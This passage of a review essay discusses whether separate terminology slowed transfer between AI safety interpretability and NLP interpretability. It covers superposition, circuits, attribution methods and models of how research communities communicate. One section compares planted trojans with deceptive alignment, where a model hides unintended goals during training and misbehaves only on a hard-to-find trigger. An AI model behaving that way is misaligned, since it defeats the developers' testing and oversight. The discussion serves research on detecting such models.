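Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, attributed more of the slow transfer to differences in vocabulary. In February 2023 he published a twelve-part series of online posts about interpretability, mainly for others in AI safety. One theme was that the AI safety community had reinvented, reframed or renamed several established lines of research.

Casper had recently co-written *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four included a significant share of work from the AI safety community. Casper took this as a sign of how much lay outside the few topics the community concentrated on. The count depends on how the survey was divided into subsections, and it cannot show how much of the safety community's work duplicated other research. Casper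 also reported hearing safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects rather than read much, and hearing them refer somewhat dismissively to everyone else's work as "traditional interpretability".

The list of renamed ideas includes circuit analysis and deceptive models, which Casper likens to program synthesis and models with trojans, respectively. It also includes a method called contrast-consistent search. Casper complained that its inventors called their classifier a probe but did not engage with the literature on probing. That case counts against blaming vocabulary, since the inventors already had the right word to search for. Casper's longest example concerns the terms "entanglement", "polysemanticity" and "superposition".

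### Do entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition coincide?

A representation is entangled if each of its units mixes several factors of variation, the separate things that can change in the data. In photographs of faces, these might be the lighting, the angle of the head and the person's age. Researchers who try to disentangle a representation usually want one unit per factor, so that changing the lighting changes only one unit's value.

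A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

Superposition is a hypothesis about storage. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a network in superposition represents more features than that by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the layer's activations *h* as a weighted sum:

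*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

Each *w* is the direction for one feature, and each *f* is that feature's value on the current input. By their definition, features are in superposition if the directions overlap and a single decoder, of a type specified in advance, can still recover each value to within a stated error.

Casper traced each word to its first use in deep learning, but cautioned that earlier uses might exist. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about entanglement in 2012. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in a 2016 paper on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector for an ambiguous word like "bank" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to unrelated things, and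 in 2020 they called them "polysemantic". Geoffrey Hinton wrote about an older, related idea in 1984: distributed representations, which spread a concept over many units.

The dates are some evidence against the idea that private jargon isolated the safety community. Arora's paper appeared in a computational linguistics journal, so two of the words Casper blamed for the isolation were already in use outside that community, one of them in NLP.

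Two small cases show how far the three terms overlap. In the first, a layer has two neurons and two features, and each neuron mixes both:

neuron A = 0.7*f*₁ + 0.7*f*₂
neuron B = 0.7*f*₁ − 0.7*f*₂

Both neurons are polysemantic, and the representation is entangled. But the features' directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition. Adding the neurons gives 1.4*f*₁ and subtracting them gives 1.4*f*₂, so anyone who knows the right rotation can recover both features exactly.

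In the other case, three features share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1. Measuring the activations along each direction gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. If the decoder replaces negative numbers with zero, it gets 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, it gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it finds the right features but halves their values. The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. No rotation can give each feature its own neuron, because there are three features and two neurons.

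| | Two features, two neurons, mixed | Three features, two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Polysemantic?** | Yes | Yes |
| **In superposition?** | No | Yes |

Entanglement and polysemanticity are therefore close to synonyms when the units are single neurons, and here Casper's criticism is fair. Superposition is one possible cause of both. Shi and colleagues list other explanations for polysemantic neurons, including a simple rotation and redundancy from noise in training, and say that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Using "superposition" as a synonym for "polysemanticity" assumes that superposition is the cause, which is still an open question.

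Researchers also measure disentanglement and superposition differently. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that the usual disentanglement scores assess whether the parts of a representation are statistically independent, while superposition is a matter of compression. A researcher who used such a score to study superposition would learn little about how many features a layer had compressed.

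Superposition is more closely related to a problem in signal processing. Researchers in sparse coding and compressed sensing ask how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. Shi and colleagues describe this as the same question. The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the decoder. If a single linear decoder must handle every combination of active features, that number grows almost with the square of how many features are active at once. If the decoder can search for the sparsest explanation, the number can grow roughly in proportion to how many are active, a result available since 2006.

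This knowledge did reach interpretability, even though the field had its own name for the problem, superposition. Mechanistic researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much longer list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of sparse coding.

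Casper says that the 2020 article mentioned the literature on entanglement only once, without a citation, and that a 2022 paper on superposition discussed it much more thoroughly, so the citation gap lasted a few years. Casper's one concrete example of a technique is the softmax linear unit, which safety researchers published in 2022. It makes neurons in a layer compete, so that each tends to represent fewer things. Competition between neurons was an old idea, and the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had used a form of it. Casper's complaint that the technique looked newer than it was is about credit, and it doesn't show that the inventors lost time or got a worse result.

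### Circuits as programs, and deception as a trojan

Casper's claim about program synthesis concerns circuit research, in which a researcher guesses what algorithm part of a network carries out and then tests the guess. Casper argued that making the guess amounts to writing a program from examples of its behaviour, which is program synthesis, or to translating the network into a more readable language. Computer scientists have textbooks on both problems and know that they are very hard at scale. Circuit researchers had succeeded on tasks like simple arithmetic, where a person can write the program by hand, but Casper thought these successes were weak evidence of how they would do on larger tasks.

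A commenter under the post replied that a connection between circuit research and program synthesis was possible but far from obvious. The commenter thought it might be sensible to suggest that circuit researchers read about program synthesis, but that calling their work a renaming of it was much too strong. The commenter added that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed that basic insights can be valuable, but answered that toy work should at some point produce competitive engineering tools, and that six years of circuit research had shown no clear trend in that direction.

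The commenter has the stronger argument about vocabulary, because two problems can be equally hard for similar reasons without being the same problem under two names. Barez and colleagues give a closer precedent for circuit analysis. In the 1990s, researchers took early neural networks for sequences and extracted finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. That work shares both the aim and the difficulty of circuit analysis.

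The comparison with trojans matters more for safety. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training, usually by adding altered examples to the data. For example, a classifier might read road signs correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Deceptive alignment is a possible failure in which a model has goals its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that they will not change it. Paul Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it is given the factors of a particular 617-digit number. Its developers could not find those factors, so they would never see it misbehave in testing.

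Casper's *EIS VIII* (2023) compares trojans and deception from the point of view of an engineer who has to debug a finished model. For that engineer, both involve a trigger that is hard to find during development, and probably a fair amount of machinery inside the network for acting on it. Methods for finding and removing trojans might therefore work on deceptive models too. *EIS VIII* also acknowledges a difference, which is that attackers plant most trojans crudely. A 2022 study had found that several detection methods failed when the planting was subtler.

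Charlie Steiner raised further objections in the comments:

- A model with a trojan usually misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger, while a deceptive model might act against its developers gradually, with no sudden change to detect.
- Someone hunting a trojan in a classifier can search for whatever pushes images towards a particular wrong label. There is no equivalent label for deception, so it is unclear what to search for.
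- Some detection methods work because a trojan leaves different statistical traces from normal processing. Deception would come out of the model's normal reasoning.

Casper agreed with much of this and added the point about gradual misbehaviour to the post. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, makes the same comparison more cautiously. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* presents theorems about backdoors that may suggest ways to deal with deception, but warns that their usefulness depends on how strong the analogy is.

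Trojans and deception are related but distinct problems, so separate names for them make sense. The names have also not kept the two literatures apart. Casper acknowledged that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans.

### Missed searches, missed citations, repeated mistakes

Separate vocabularies slowed transfer only if researchers missed relevant work because it used different terms, and missing it set back their research. The evidence is better for some parts of this argument than for others.

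Shi and colleagues published their search terms, which lets readers examine the first part directly. They searched for nine terms, including "superposition", "polysemanticity", "monosemanticity" and "dictionary learning", but not "entanglement" or "disentanglement". They also had to exclude quantum superposition and several other unrelated uses of the word. More than three years after Casper's complaint, a careful search on superposition could still miss papers that use only the older term, "disentanglement". But Shi and colleagues also followed citations backwards and forwards from the papers they found, which can recover work that keywords miss. They may also have left the term out deliberately, since disentanglement is a different problem in the ways described above.

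Missed citations are easier to document than to explain. The ones Belinkov complains about could result from a vocabulary barrier, or from authors never looking for related work. Tutorials that cover work only from 2021 onward would produce the same gap even if the subfields used identical terms. Different vocabularies could still prolong the gap, because people search with the terms they learned from their first reading list.

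The most serious harm from separate vocabularies would be repeated mistakes, and there is at least one plausible example. Around 2018, NLP researchers found that, without careful experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who knew this had a reason to check new interpretability methods against random baselines. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study that applied such a check to sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well on several common evaluations as fully trained ones. By then, many teams had been using sparse autoencoders for over two years. It is hard to say whether different vocabularies delayed the check, because Saphra and Wiegreffe had pointed out by 2024, in terms that both communities understood, that many criticisms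 of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders.

The complaint has continued since the arguments of 2023. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) urges mechanistic researchers to draw on related work from outside their community. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest to a full explanation of the problem. It says that other fields work on the same problems "often under different terminologies", and blames the disconnect for missed literature, lost collaboration, redefined concepts, rediscovered techniques and overlooked baselines. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) say that differing terminologies contributed to the tension between the two communities. All three works cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on this subject, so they show that the complaint has spread but add little independent evidence for it. None measures how much duplicated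 work the different terms caused.

By late 2026, Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, were describing the separation mostly in the past tense. They say that NLP and vision researchers had asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but that people often treated their work as separate lines of research. They now see scattered communities converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and they trace its history to neural network research of the 1980s.

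Usage of the disputed words is converging too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines disentanglement as turning a polysemantic signal into monosemantic parts, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise use "feature disentanglement" for resolving polysemanticity. A search for "disentanglement" will now find some mechanistic papers it would once have missed, but the word now has two meanings. A reader who learned it from the older literature may expect a handful of statistically independent factors and instead find a sparse autoencoder with thousands of overlapping directions.

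## The case that separate vocabularies are useful, or only a symptom

There are two objections to the argument that separate vocabularies slow transfer. The first is that they do more good than harm, because a group that describes a problem in its own way may notice something that others missed. The second is that they have little effect either way, because researchers who attend different meetings and depend on different funders would ignore each other even if they used the same terms.

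### Defences of renaming

Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* accused AI safety researchers of renaming, and several readers defended the practice in the comments. One commenter thought it completely normal for groups working on the same topic to have their own terms and ways of thinking. The commenter saw a problem only when the terms differ because a group is isolated and that isolation wastes effort, and thought Casper's evidence fitted either situation. A convincing case, in the commenter's view, would need either a result that one group had claimed as new and the earlier paper that contained it, or a confusion that had wasted somebody's time. The commenter did not think missing citations were enough, because nobody can engage with everything in a large and messy literature.

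The same commenter argued that two groups often publish on the same concept but much more rarely do the same technical work. Another exchange under the post gives an example. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard approach to causality, which starts from a list of variables, such as smoking and lung cancer. Finite factored sets are a framework from the AI safety community that doesn't require such a list. One reader pointed out that many academics were also studying causality without variables chosen in advance. When another reader asked where the framework already appeared in the academic work, the first agreed that the two approaches were distinct and shared only a question. But the first reader doubted that people would find much that was new without reading the hundreds of others who had worked on that question. So the separate name was justified in this case, but ignoring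 the other literature was still a risk.

A third defence is that people who rebuild a method from scratch learn how it works, when they may have learned only what it produces by borrowing it. A new formulation can also make it easier to see consequences that were hard to see in the old one, since nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know.

Physics has a good example. A student who uses Newton's laws to work out how a pendulum swings has to keep track of gravity and the pull of the rod. In Joseph-Louis Lagrange's version of mechanics, published a century later, the student writes down the pendulum's energy in terms of its angle and doesn't need the pull of the rod. Both versions give the same equation for the motion. Lagrange's added no new facts about pendulums, but physicists later built much of quantum theory on it and on a related version by William Rowan Hamilton.

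However, Lagrange knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly, so the example supports describing old ideas in new ways only after reading the old work. A new description is also more useful when its author points out the connection to the older one, since readers who know it can then tell what is new.

Casper replied similarly, accepting that reframing can be productive but doubting that it reliably is, and asked what anyone had gained from studying entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition in separate literatures. Casper had found the terms confusing. The disentanglement literature had also produced several useful methods for making networks easier to interpret from the start, and Casper thought the safety community had produced none. The first commenter answered that if isolation can help or harm, the critic has to show that it did harm in this case.

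There is some evidence that the mechanistic researchers' approach added to earlier NLP research. That research had described the behaviour of individual attention heads, the components that direct a model's attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with going further by explaining how pairs of heads work together, a result that excited NLP researchers. Mechanistic researchers also more often used causal experiments to check their interpretations of attention patterns. It is hard to say how much their separate vocabulary contributed, because they also had different training and goals.

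A more modest defence is that renaming usually does no harm. In *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented*, a discussion on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one contributor says it does no material harm if a student calls the idea "superposition" and thinks it came from the forum. The contributor thinks only people doing research or outreach need to worry, and recommends more scholarship and humility to them, but this group includes most of the people whose work matters for transfer.

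### How less communication can help

Philosophers of science have a formal argument that researchers can know too much about each other's results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only those who favour the new one collect evidence about it.

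Suppose the new treatment really is better, but C and D, who try it, both have disappointing results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers hear both results, they update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. For D, who starts with a belief of 0.66 that the new treatment is better, the calculation is:

(0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.46

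| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, before | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone's belief is now below 0.5, so all four use the old treatment. Nobody collects any more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have tried the new treatment again.

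Zollman then simulated larger groups. In the cycle, researchers form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, while in the complete network everyone hears from everyone. Groups in the cycle settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. In groups of six, about four times as many people changed treatment after a disappointing round in the complete network as in the most reliable network.

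A case from medicine resembles the model. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, using a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and worked on reducing acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. If fewer people had read or believed Palmer's study, more researchers might have kept looking.

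*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists noisy communication among the things that can help a group solve problems, because it keeps several possible solutions under consideration for longer. By analogy, different vocabularies could add such noise, and two communities that cannot easily read each other's papers might be less likely to share mistakes.

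### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. In the original, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is hard to detect. With ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time.

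The advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

Less communication therefore helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for researchers to keep testing an option that looks slightly worse, or to demand more data before giving it up, than to be kept uninformed. They also discuss a related model in which researchers sometimes try the option they currently like less. When researchers did this often enough, the complete network did better than the cycle.

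Interpretability meets some of these conditions. Its methods are often hard to compare, but it has far more than ten researchers, and they do not all choose between the same two options.

Zollman's results also give little support to near-total separation. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had just enough links to keep everyone connected, and Zollman recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected. If differing vocabularies stopped almost everything from passing between two communities, they would block corrections, such as the NLP researchers' warning about random baselines, as well as mistakes. In later simulations, Zollman found that stubborn beliefs could protect a group in the same way as limited communication. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree on the better option.

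### The cost of agreeing on a measure

Koch and Peterson (2024) make a historical argument for variety in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They say that shared benchmarks turned AI research into a monoculture, a field that pursues one very productive approach at the expense of all others. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worked on several families of models, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. These had similar accuracy but different strengths; decision trees, for example, were easier to explain. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods worked well with little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

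Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers appeared on each family from 1993 to 2018. Research on neural networks grew sharply in 2013, while research on the other families stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing quickly, the other families' share of it shrank. When the best-known venues reward the highest score, it is safest for a researcher to start from the current top-scoring method and improve it slightly. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

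Benchmarks were one of several causes. Neural networks could exploit graphics chips and very large datasets in ways other families of methods could not, and the companies with the data and chips preferred to keep scaling up. Koch and Peterson also say that progress became faster, and they believe no one can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse overall.

Their account of earlier decades is a warning about too much variety. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers had many theories of intelligence and no accepted way to choose among them, so rival camps argued without settling much. In 1987 DARPA ran a speech recognition contest, scored by a crude count of correct words, between a system of hand-written rules and a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won clearly the next year against a larger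 field, settling a question that had been debated for years.

This fits Zollman's later conclusion that variety helps a community only for a time. Researchers need to try several approaches, but they also need a way to stop. A shared score can lead them to stop too early. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticizes machine learning's reliance on benchmarks, cites evidence that the method that comes out ahead often depends more on the choice of test set than on the methods themselves. A field that settles on a winner from one unrepresentative test is in much the same position as Zollman's four researchers.

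Koch and Peterson give good reason to be careful about adopting a single measure of a good explanation, but little reason to worry about a shared glossary. Researchers lose publications and funding if they ignore the dominant benchmark, but they lose very little by learning what another community calls a method.

### Barriers that would remain if everyone used the same words

Those who see different vocabularies as a symptom can point to the many other things that kept the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe several of them.

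Some of the separation between the subfields had to do with where people shared results. Besides their online forums, mechanistic interpretability researchers used chat groups and invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, because they thought the findings could help others build dangerous systems. An NLP researcher could not have found a result shared only at a private workshop, even if it was described in familiar terms.

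Another barrier was the Association for Computational Linguistics' policy on preprints (papers posted online before peer review), which discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting work. The association has since dropped the policy. Yonatan Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, and the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel with some of them. Neel Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community's efforts to engage with academia had not extended to specialist NLP venues. Its members preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own.

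Funding and training were also separate. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Newcomers often entered the field through the MATS programme, or through student societies at elite universities, where members discussed interpretability and the risk of human extinction over free meals. A newcomer's mentors, funders and friends could all belong to the same community.

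The best evidence for this view is Saphra and Wiegreffe's observation that the communities remained partly separate even after NLP researchers adopted the label "mechanistic". NLP researchers still drew more on linguistics and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, while mechanistic researchers still took many of their topics from Anthropic. When Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, a rush of similar work followed, although NLP researchers had been interested in sparse encodings since at least 2018.

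This test is imperfect because the communities came to share one prestigious label, but not the dozens of technical terms needed to search for methods. If NLP researchers had learned to look for "superposition", and mechanistic researchers for "disentanglement", the effect might have been larger.

Contact has since increased. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several non-profits and universities, including both Nanda and Casper. In 2023, a reader of Casper's post had suggested that the safety community was overlooking research by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description of a network matches what happens inside it. Two years later, Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organized a meeting of academic and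 industry researchers on the next five years of the field. Potts took part and wrote a discussion paper for it, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025).

NLP researchers took up the label only after mechanistic papers had reached academic conferences, which fits the idea that shared vocabulary follows contact. But different vocabularies that began as a symptom of separation can become a cause of it. Students who learn their terms from one community's tutorials will search with those terms, even after the meetings have opened to everyone.

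### Knowledge that is not in the papers

Some knowledge is hard to write down in any vocabulary. Sociologists call it tacit knowledge, and people usually pick it up by practising alongside someone who has it. The radar engineers who learned techniques from colleagues in their own group were acquiring tacit knowledge.

Koch and Peterson say that training a large neural network takes tacit knowledge, intuition and potentially thousands of false starts. This was one reason researchers in the early 2000s preferred other methods. Neural networks were not guaranteed to find the best solution, and getting acceptable results took a lot of adjustment by hand. A newcomer could not learn which adjustments to try from the published description of a network.

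Tacit knowledge should matter more for some interpretability methods than for others. Sparse autoencoders have to be trained, so a team may know the method's name, understand the paper and still get poor results. Computing a gradient saliency map takes much less skill because standard software can do it. If tacit knowledge is an important barrier, saliency maps should have spread between subfields much more easily than sparse autoencoders, whatever each subfield calls them.

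Tacit knowledge also lends some support to the advice, which Casper criticized, to start projects rather than read much. Casper agreed that experience on projects is irreplaceable. Newcomers who only read will not learn which results are fragile, but if they only work on projects, they may spend months finding out what a paper from another field could have explained in an afternoon.

### Search by meaning

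If words are a barrier, newer search tools should have lowered it. Instead of matching keywords, many of these tools use a language model to turn the query and each paper's abstract into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The tool then ranks papers by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the query's, which people usually measure with the cosine of the angle between them:

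similarity = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* is the query's embedding and *p* is the paper's. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Two texts can score highly without sharing an important word. The method can also help with homonyms, because the words around "superposition" in a physics paper differ from those around it in a paper on neural networks. Researchers can also describe a problem to a chatbot in ordinary language and ask what other fields call it.

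These tools have limits. Some embedding models learn partly from citations, assuming that papers are similar in meaning to those they cite. Such a model could place two communities further apart because they don't cite each other, reproducing the gap a researcher wanted to close. The tools also cannot help someone who has no reason to search, which was the obstacle in Swanson's case of fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

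Recent surveys suggest that word matching still matters. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), Sarpong and Commey (2026), and Shi et al. (2026) all searched databases with lists of keywords, years after search by meaning had become widely available. But survey authors have a good reason to use keywords, since other people can repeat and check the search. Their methods may therefore be poor evidence of how researchers look for papers day to day. It remains uncertain how much search by meaning has changed what people read and cite across subfields.

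A useful experiment would be to give researchers a problem that another subfield has already worked on, then compare what they find using keyword search and search by meaning. If search by meaning turned up much more of the relevant work and the researchers used it, that would suggest differing vocabularies had been a real obstacle. If they found the work but ignored it, the obstacle would be something other than vocabulary.

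### What would separate the three views

The three views lead to different expectations about evidence that already exists:

| Question | If separate words slow transfer | If separate words are useful | If separate words are a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do paired terms, such as "attribution" and "saliency", name the same thing? | Often, so the second name hides relevant work | Often not, so each name marks a real difference | They may or may not, and it makes little difference to transfer |
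| Do papers with more jargon reach fewer outside readers? | Yes, even among authors with similar contacts and venues | Perhaps, but specialists gain precision | Mostly because their authors also have fewer outside contacts |
| Why did a community relearn a known result? | It searched with the wrong words | Relearning it added something new | It had no contact with the people who knew, or no reason to ask them |
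| What happens when subfields share definitions or benchmarks? | Shared definitions speed up transfer | Transfer speeds up, but researchers try fewer approaches | Shared tasks, tools and rewards speed up transfer, even where the words still differ |

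## Whether attribution and saliency name the same thing

Different words can hide relevant work only if they refer to the same thing. This is easier to check for "attribution" and "saliency" than for most pairs of terms, because the people who use them can write down what they compute. Some of the formulas measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a feature, while others divide the output among the features, and the two kinds of score can differ completely for the same prediction.

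### Five ways to score a feature

Let f(x) be a model's output, such as its score for "cat", for an input x, and let xᵢ be one feature of x. Several methods also need a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information. For photographs, researchers often choose a black image.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gradient saliency map for image classifiers. They began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A neural network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear model can approximate it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients:

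saliency = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects without any training data on object locations.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

score = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Attribution keeps the sign, so it can show that a feature counted against a class. The saliency formula takes an absolute value, which removes that information.

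Occlusion removes a feature and measures how far the output falls:

score = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced occlusion for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered parts of a picture and watched how the classifier's output changed, which they called a "sensitivity analysis".

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients:

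score = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x. The method multiplies that average by the feature's change from b to x. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of their method SHAP. For a model with n features:

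score = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The formula gives the average change in the output from adding feature i, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The scores for all the features add up to the total change in the output.

### One example, two answers

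Suppose the model is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which adds two features and caps the sum at 1, like an alarm that either of two sensors can set off. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) draws the same function as a small network to illustrate saturation, where the output has stopped responding to its inputs.

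At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the limit, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output. Both gradients are 0, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. Occlusion also gives 0, because setting x₁ to 0 leaves x₂ at 1 and the output at 1.

Integrated gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, while the sum is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and each feature moves by 1, so each feature gets a score of 0.5.

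The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be added. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reaction to a small change |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | Estimated effect of removal, from the gradient alone |
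| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Actual effect of removing one feature |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Share of the output |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Share of the output |

A score of zero for each sensor is the right answer to whether the alarm would still sound if one sensor failed, but the wrong answer to what set the alarm off, since it suggests that neither sensor contributed.

The methods group differently at (0.6, 0), where the model is not saturated and the output is 0.6. Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give 0.6 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The plain gradient gives 1 to both, including the absent x₂, because raising either would raise the output. A black pixel in a photograph can therefore be bright on a gradient saliency map, while integrated gradients with a black baseline must give it zero.

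### When the words can be exchanged

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. A model predicts that the first will return 1.05 times the money put in, and the second 10 times. Somebody has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. (Their words add a small confusion of their own, because Sarpong and Commey use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, which covers both.)

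In a linear model, the two kinds of scores are guaranteed to match only if every feature is exactly 1 above its baseline, as when each feature records whether a word is present in a text. Ancona and colleagues also write that the two kinds converge when a model is linear, but their own example is linear and gives opposite rankings.

Whether "saliency" and "attribution" are synonyms therefore depends on what a writer means by "saliency". *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses "saliency map" for a picture of any method's attribution scores. In that broad sense the words are interchangeable for images, except that "attribution" refers to the scores and "saliency map" to the picture of them, and a literature search should include both. In the narrow sense of Simonyan and colleagues, saliency is the size of the gradient. It does not measure a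 feature's share of the output, and a reader who assumes it does may wrongly dismiss features that a saturated model relied on. The first section's list of seven names for these pictures includes both "sensitivity map" and "feature contribution", although sensitivity does not measure contribution.

Related terms are also used inconsistently. The property that scores add up to the change in output has four names that are synonyms or close to it. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "completeness", Shrikumar and colleagues call it "summation-to-delta", Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy", and game theorists call it "efficiency". "Sensitivity", by contrast, has two meanings. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a rule: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule, even though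 it measures sensitivity in the everyday sense.

Even among methods that divide up the output, "attribution" can refer to different quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

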